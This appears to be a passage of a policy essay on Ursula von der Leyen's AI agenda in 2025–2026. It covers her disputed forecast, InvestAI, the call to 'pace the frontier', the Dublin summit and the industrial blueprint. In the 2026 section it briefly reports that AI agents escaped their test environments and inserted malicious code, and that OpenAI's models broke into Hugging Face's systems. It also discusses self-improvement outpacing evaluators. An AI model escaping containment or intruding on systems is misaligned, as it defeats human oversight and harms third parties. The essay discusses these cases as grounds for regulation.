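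On 10 November the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). More than 200 people had signed within a week. The signatories called the remark unscientific and inaccurate, and said she had relied on marketing by the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The ICCL had obtained the Commission's sources through a freedom of information request, according to *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025).

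The Commission's list was a little better than the letter suggested. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reports that the Commission also cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and Yoshua Bengio, who doesn't sell an AI product. Still, three of the four people it named profit from high expectations of AI. The Commission took about three months to reply, and the ICCL found that at least one link in the reply came from ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. This suggests that the Commission gathered at least some of its evidence after the speech.

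A spokesperson quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in 2026, only "saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". Von der Leyen's "we expect this to happen already next year" is plainly a prediction, though "approach human reasoning" is a weaker claim than human-level AI. The spokesperson would have done better to defend it.

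The prediction has held up well. During 2026 AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures that had defeated experts for decades, so in mathematics the word "approach" understates their ability. They now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fail at many jobs that a competent professional would complete, but she did not forecast human-level ability at everything. The scientists were wrong to call the forecast inaccurate, though they were right that people with something to sell are unreliable sources.

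Even a small chance of such rapid change would justify keeping some money in reserve, so her argument for a flexible budget did not depend on the forecast being exact. The forecast was also a reason to ask whether the AI Act's systemic-risk duties were strong enough, but she did not raise that question in the speech.

### Explanations for the turn to investment

One explanation is Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness, published in September 2024, five months before the Paris summit. It argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity largely because it had missed out on digital technology. A year later, in her *Opening keynote speech by President von der Leyen* (2025) at a conference on the report, she told Draghi that his wish for "a roadmap for action" was "exactly what we were looking for". Politicians tend to praise a report on its anniversary, so her remark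 is better evidence of how she justified her policy than of what caused it. But the timing fits, and she had asked for the report in 2023, so her concern about competitiveness was not new.

CIO Africa's *EU Unveils €200 Billion InvestAI Initiative Amid Intensifying Global AI Race* presents InvestAI as a response to Stargate, the $500 billion plan for American AI infrastructure that President Trump had announced in January 2025. The two announcements were three weeks apart, and von der Leyen spoke in Paris of a race with the US and China. But she did not mention Stargate, and three weeks is a short time to collect €150 billion in pledges. Stargate may have influenced the size of the total she announced more than the decision to invest.

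American threats explain InvestAI less well. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch's *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty* (2025) urged her to resist Trump, who was threatening tariffs and export controls against countries that regulate American technology companies. These threats may have encouraged the Commission to soften the AI Act that November. But InvestAI was already half a year old when the letter appeared, and threats against European rules are not an obvious reason to build data centres.

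Reducing dependence on foreign technology seems to have become a more important reason for the plan during 2025. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. Shrishak and Birhane report that the Commission itself paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. Von der Leyen did not use the word "independence" in Paris, but by September it was her main argument for European AI. When the gigafactory call opened in 2026, DW (2026) described its purpose as greater computing independence. Concern about dependence therefore better explains why she kept to the policy than why she began it. The plan's reliance on American chips also limits how much independence it can bring.

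Shrishak and Birhane's less flattering explanation is that the Commission believed what technology executives told it. The Commission's list of sources for the human-reasoning remark partly supports this explanation, as does the action plan's line about artificial general intelligence. But the Draghi report had already given von der Leyen an economic case for investing in AI that did not depend on AI approaching human reasoning by 2026.

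## 2026: a call to slow frontier AI and to spend €500 billion

In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen backed a slowdown of the most advanced AI. According to the European Commission's collection of quotes from the speech, she called herself "an optimist" about what AI could do for humanity, "if we get it right". She added that unless Europe dealt with the risks, it would "never be able to unlock AI's possibilities".

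She named hacking, autonomous agents and self-improving models as dangers. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her as warning of hacking "on a level we never thought possible". She also pointed to recent cases in which agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code.

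She called the third danger "self-recursive models". Researchers usually call the process recursive self-improvement. A lab uses its model to do AI research, the research produces a better model, and that model does the next round faster. If each round takes less time than the last, evaluators and governments have less and less time to test a model before its successor arrives. This danger best supports a slowdown, because better security might deal with hacking and runaway agents without one.

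She called the AI Act "a crucial piece" of the guardrails and promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other "like-minded partners" on evaluation, verification and early warning. Verification presumably means checking that companies or governments keep their agreements, and early warning resembles the alert system she had proposed at Bletchley Park. Britain is a useful partner because its government has an institute that tests frontier models, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. She did not name the United States or China, where most frontier labs are, as partners.

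Von der Leyen said she would invite "the main frontier labs" to discuss how the EU could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

### What "pace the frontier" means

The phrase comes from an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published four days earlier. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei asked competing labs to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, let outside evaluators work inside the labs, and apply to the US government for an antitrust exemption.

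Each part of the plan depends on the others. A lab that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so the labs need an agreement. They will not trust an agreement unless someone can check that everyone is following it, and an evaluator stationed inside a lab can see unreleased models. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so the plan includes an exemption.

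An American exemption would not protect the labs in Europe. The EU treaties also prohibit agreements between competitors that limit "technical development", and the Commission enforces that ban. The treaties allow exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress and benefit consumers, but an agreement to slow progress does not fit that description well. Von der Leyen could therefore probably help the labs most by stating clearly what they may agree on. The Commission's summary of the speech mentions "support" but does not specify what kind.

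Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, backed Amodei on the day his essay appeared. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, writing on 15 September that competition already gives labs an incentive to build safely, as Stanciuc reports. This is true of faults that customers notice, because they can take their business elsewhere. It is less true of harm to outsiders, such as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which could have happened whether or not Hugging Face was an OpenAI customer.

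US officials and some technology executives also objected that a slowdown could give China an advantage. That depends on how far ahead the American labs are and how long they slow down. With a long lead, they could pause briefly and stay ahead, but a long pause would require China's agreement, or at least a way to know what Chinese labs were doing. Von der Leyen's plan to work with like-minded countries provides neither.

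### "Then we should be too"

Von der Leyen's own argument for a slowdown was brief. She told the Parliament that chief executives of the most advanced companies say "it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models", and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". LaCasse quotes both remarks in *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities*.

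This argument has some merit. Developers see their models months before anyone else does, and they seem to be speaking against their own interest, since slowing down would reduce their sales. That makes them more credible sources here than they were for the Commission's 2025 forecast about human reasoning, which suited their business.

But the people developing the technology disagreed, since Zuckerberg had contradicted the others the day before. Von der Leyen could answer that Meta is not among the most advanced companies, though her argument would then depend on which companies she counts as the most advanced. A slowdown could also serve the executives' interests. If everyone slows down, rivals find it harder to catch up with the leading company, and almost any industry would like permission to coordinate. A company can also call for a slowdown without giving up much, as long as it doesn't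 actually slow down.

Another problem with the inference is that it would commit von der Leyen to agreeing if the same executives announced next year that the danger had passed. They know a great deal about what their models can do, but they have no more right than anyone else to decide how much risk the public should accept.

Her conclusion is probably right anyway, and she had better evidence for it. She mentioned the break-outs, which the labs had disclosed although this did some harm to their reputations. She could also have cited the UN panel's July report.

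### Borrowed words and missing rules

Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, told Soares and Jahangir that she was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". The copying is hard to deny, but a regulator should want outside evaluators in the labs whoever suggests them. Crider's objection is stronger when applied to the word "support". If Europe only supports the industry's efforts, the industry decides how much to slow down and when to stop, even though the Commission is supposed to supervise these companies.

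Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, called the speech "unusually direct" about advanced models but said it left out clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control.

The best reply is that the AI Act already does some of this. Two members of the European Parliament made this point shortly before the speech, in response to warnings from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher. According to LaCasse, Michael McNamara said the EU "has already legislated for exactly this scenario", and Brando Benifei said it must now "fully" enforce the duties on systemic-risk models. They have a good case on independent evaluation, because the AI Office can test a model itself, but not on red lines, because the Act doesn't specify any capability at which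 a company must stop. The Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, but Uuk's question about what would lead it to do so remains unanswered.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate". His criticism has little to do with frontier models, because the AI omnibus did not change the obligations that cover them.

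### Can Europe slow labs that are elsewhere?

Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) describes a mixed response from members of the Parliament, with sceptics pointing out that most leading AI developers are outside Europe.

Von der Leyen's side can reply that the EU has influence over the labs because they want European customers. A company that has to test a model thoroughly before selling it in the EU may well do the same everywhere, because it sells much the same model around the world. But the EU has the least influence over self-improvement, the danger that best justifies a slowdown, because it happens before a company sells the model. A lab could keep its best model for its own research and sell Europeans an older one.

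Europe's other source of influence is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Tighter export limits on those machines could eventually slow AI development in many countries. But the Dutch government grants the export licences, and Europe's own gigafactories will need the chips. The EU can't impose a slowdown, but it can probably help with one that the American labs or their government want.

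The meeting with the labs would have been a first test of how much Europe could help. Von der Leyen gave no date and named no companies, and by early December no news outlet appears to have reported that the meeting had taken place. It may have happened privately, though a Commission President who announces a meeting to the Parliament would normally want it known.

### Value without the frontier

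Von der Leyen also told the Parliament that Europeans did not need to develop frontier technology "to be the ones who draw the greatest value from it". A year earlier, she had called a European AI essential for independence. Soares and Jahangir call her new position a major shift.

A factory or hospital gains from a model that works well on its own problems, and making one work takes engineering knowledge and good data, which Europe has. If several companies sell similar models, the price falls and most of the benefit goes to the users. Von der Leyen later said that 37% of European companies used AI and that the share in Finland was 66%, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026), a Danish report. These figures are weak evidence of how much companies gain from AI, since a firm that drafts its emails with a chatbot may count the same as one that has automated a production line.

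Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, agreed that Europe does not have to win the race to build the largest models. But she warned that frontier expertise compounds, because people who build the best models learn how to build the next ones, attract other skilled people, and get better at evaluating AI systems. Europe therefore needs "enough technical depth in models and hardware" to keep any advantage in using AI. Expertise in evaluation also matters for safety, because if the AI Office can't find people who understand frontier models, it will have to rely on the labs' own claims about what their models can do.

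The claim also depends on other countries continuing to sell Europe their best models, which they might not do. In June 2026, US authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. Von der Leyen responded at a G7 meeting in Evian, with Amodei present. She told leaders that both sides had an interest in Europeans being able to "safely use the best AI models".

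By 30 November she sounded more worried. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*, a Turkish account of her press conference that day, reports that she called access to the most advanced models vital to prosperity and a matter of geopolitical power. She cited the American restrictions and a Chinese proposal in October to control exports of model parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. She said that if Europe had to rely on foreign AI, its progress would be at the mercy of others. This is a strong objection to her own September argument, because a country can get the most value from a technology it doesn't make only as long as it can buy it.

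### The Dublin summit

EU leaders held their first summit devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November. European Council president António Costa wrote in his invitation that they needed "a first dedicated discussion" of the subject. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an agenda that put competitiveness first, with funding and red tape ahead of safeguards. The leaders also had to make time for Ukraine, because American envoys had just flown in to meet President Zelenskyy.

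Two guests briefed the EU leaders: Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of AI models, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that the discussion covered how to build up a European industry and how to develop AI responsibly.

The leaders discussed how to counter the risks of AI, and Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister and host, said afterwards that Europe was well placed to regulate. They do not appear to have agreed on anything about the pace of frontier AI. The informal summit was meant to give the Commission the leaders' views, and its clearest result was support for the Commission's work on plans, or "visions", for five sectors.

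Afterwards von der Leyen said that Europe needed "massive" investment, "at least 500 billion euros" by the Commission's estimates. B.T. presents this as the cost of computing power. At her press conference on 30 November, she also included rare earths, energy, chips and AI applications in the figure. She said the private sector should provide most of the money.

The €500 billion is thus an estimate of what Europe needs, and nobody has promised to pay it. It is two and a half times the €200 billion of InvestAI and a quarter of the EU budget that von der Leyen had proposed for 2028–2034. She acknowledged that many European start-ups lacked funding and that the large investments in chips and computing power were still missing.

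### The five sector plans

In September von der Leyen had promised initiatives by November for health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. In Dublin she said the first would come in two weeks.

On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, her special envoy for industrial AI and a former co-head of the software company SAP, gave her a blueprint that covers all five sectors and adds robotics. The News International's *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026) lists its ten initiatives, six for these industries and four for AI models, governance, computing power and semiconductors. The health initiative concerns preventive and personalised care. Each initiative has a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months.

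The blueprint is non-binding advice. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that the Commission will review the recommendations. The public can comment until 22 January 2027, and an assessment of progress is due in March. Von der Leyen met her November deadline with an adviser's report, but the Commission had not yet turned any of the five sector plans into policy.

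Snabe had planned to report in March 2027. He brought the work forward because AI was advancing so quickly, according to *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (Vyggo, 2026). Von der Leyen also concluded that Europe had to move faster, saying that European innovation must reach "our hospitals, factories and farms in months". In September, she had given fast progress as her reason for slowing frontier AI. The two responses can be compatible, because a hospital can adopt existing AI quickly while a lab develops new AI slowly.

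One of the blueprint's targets is much harder to meet than it sounds. Snabe wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing power to rise from under 5% to 15% by 2030. Suppose that the world's total quadruples by then:

Europe now: 5% of 1 = 0.05  
Europe in 2030: 15% of 4 = 0.60

European capacity would have to grow twelvefold, and Europe would have to build about 18% of the world's new capacity (0.55 out of 3). According to the blueprint, it currently attracts only 5–6% of private investment in AI. The Commission's 2025 goal of tripling data centre capacity would fall far short. Europe's share would even fall if world capacity quadrupled while its own tripled.

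### Slowing down while building more

Computing power is one of the main requirements for training a frontier model, so von der Leyen's two aims conflict. On 30 November she said the gigafactories were meant to let European companies train their most advanced models and that there could be no more delays. She also said Europe might be behind in developing the most advanced models and needed to speed up. If Europe catches up, any agreement to slow down will have to include more companies, and evaluators will have more labs to monitor.

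For now the conflict is small. According to the blueprint, American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and European developers, including British ones, two. A European company that trains a model weaker than those already on sale in America does not advance the frontier. Much of the new computing power would also go to running existing models. Von der Leyen mentioned a network of AI-supported cancer screening centres that about 350 health organisations have joined, and such work needs computers but not a better frontier model. And as long as advanced chips are scarce, American labs can't use the ones that go to European gigafactories.

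The aims would conflict if Europe caught up and then exempted its own companies from the slowdown it had asked of others. The gigafactories give public authorities a way to prevent this, because the EU and national governments will be large customers. They could reserve some of their computing time for safety tests, or require anyone who trains a very large model at a site to admit outside evaluators. Von der Leyen does not seem to have proposed either.
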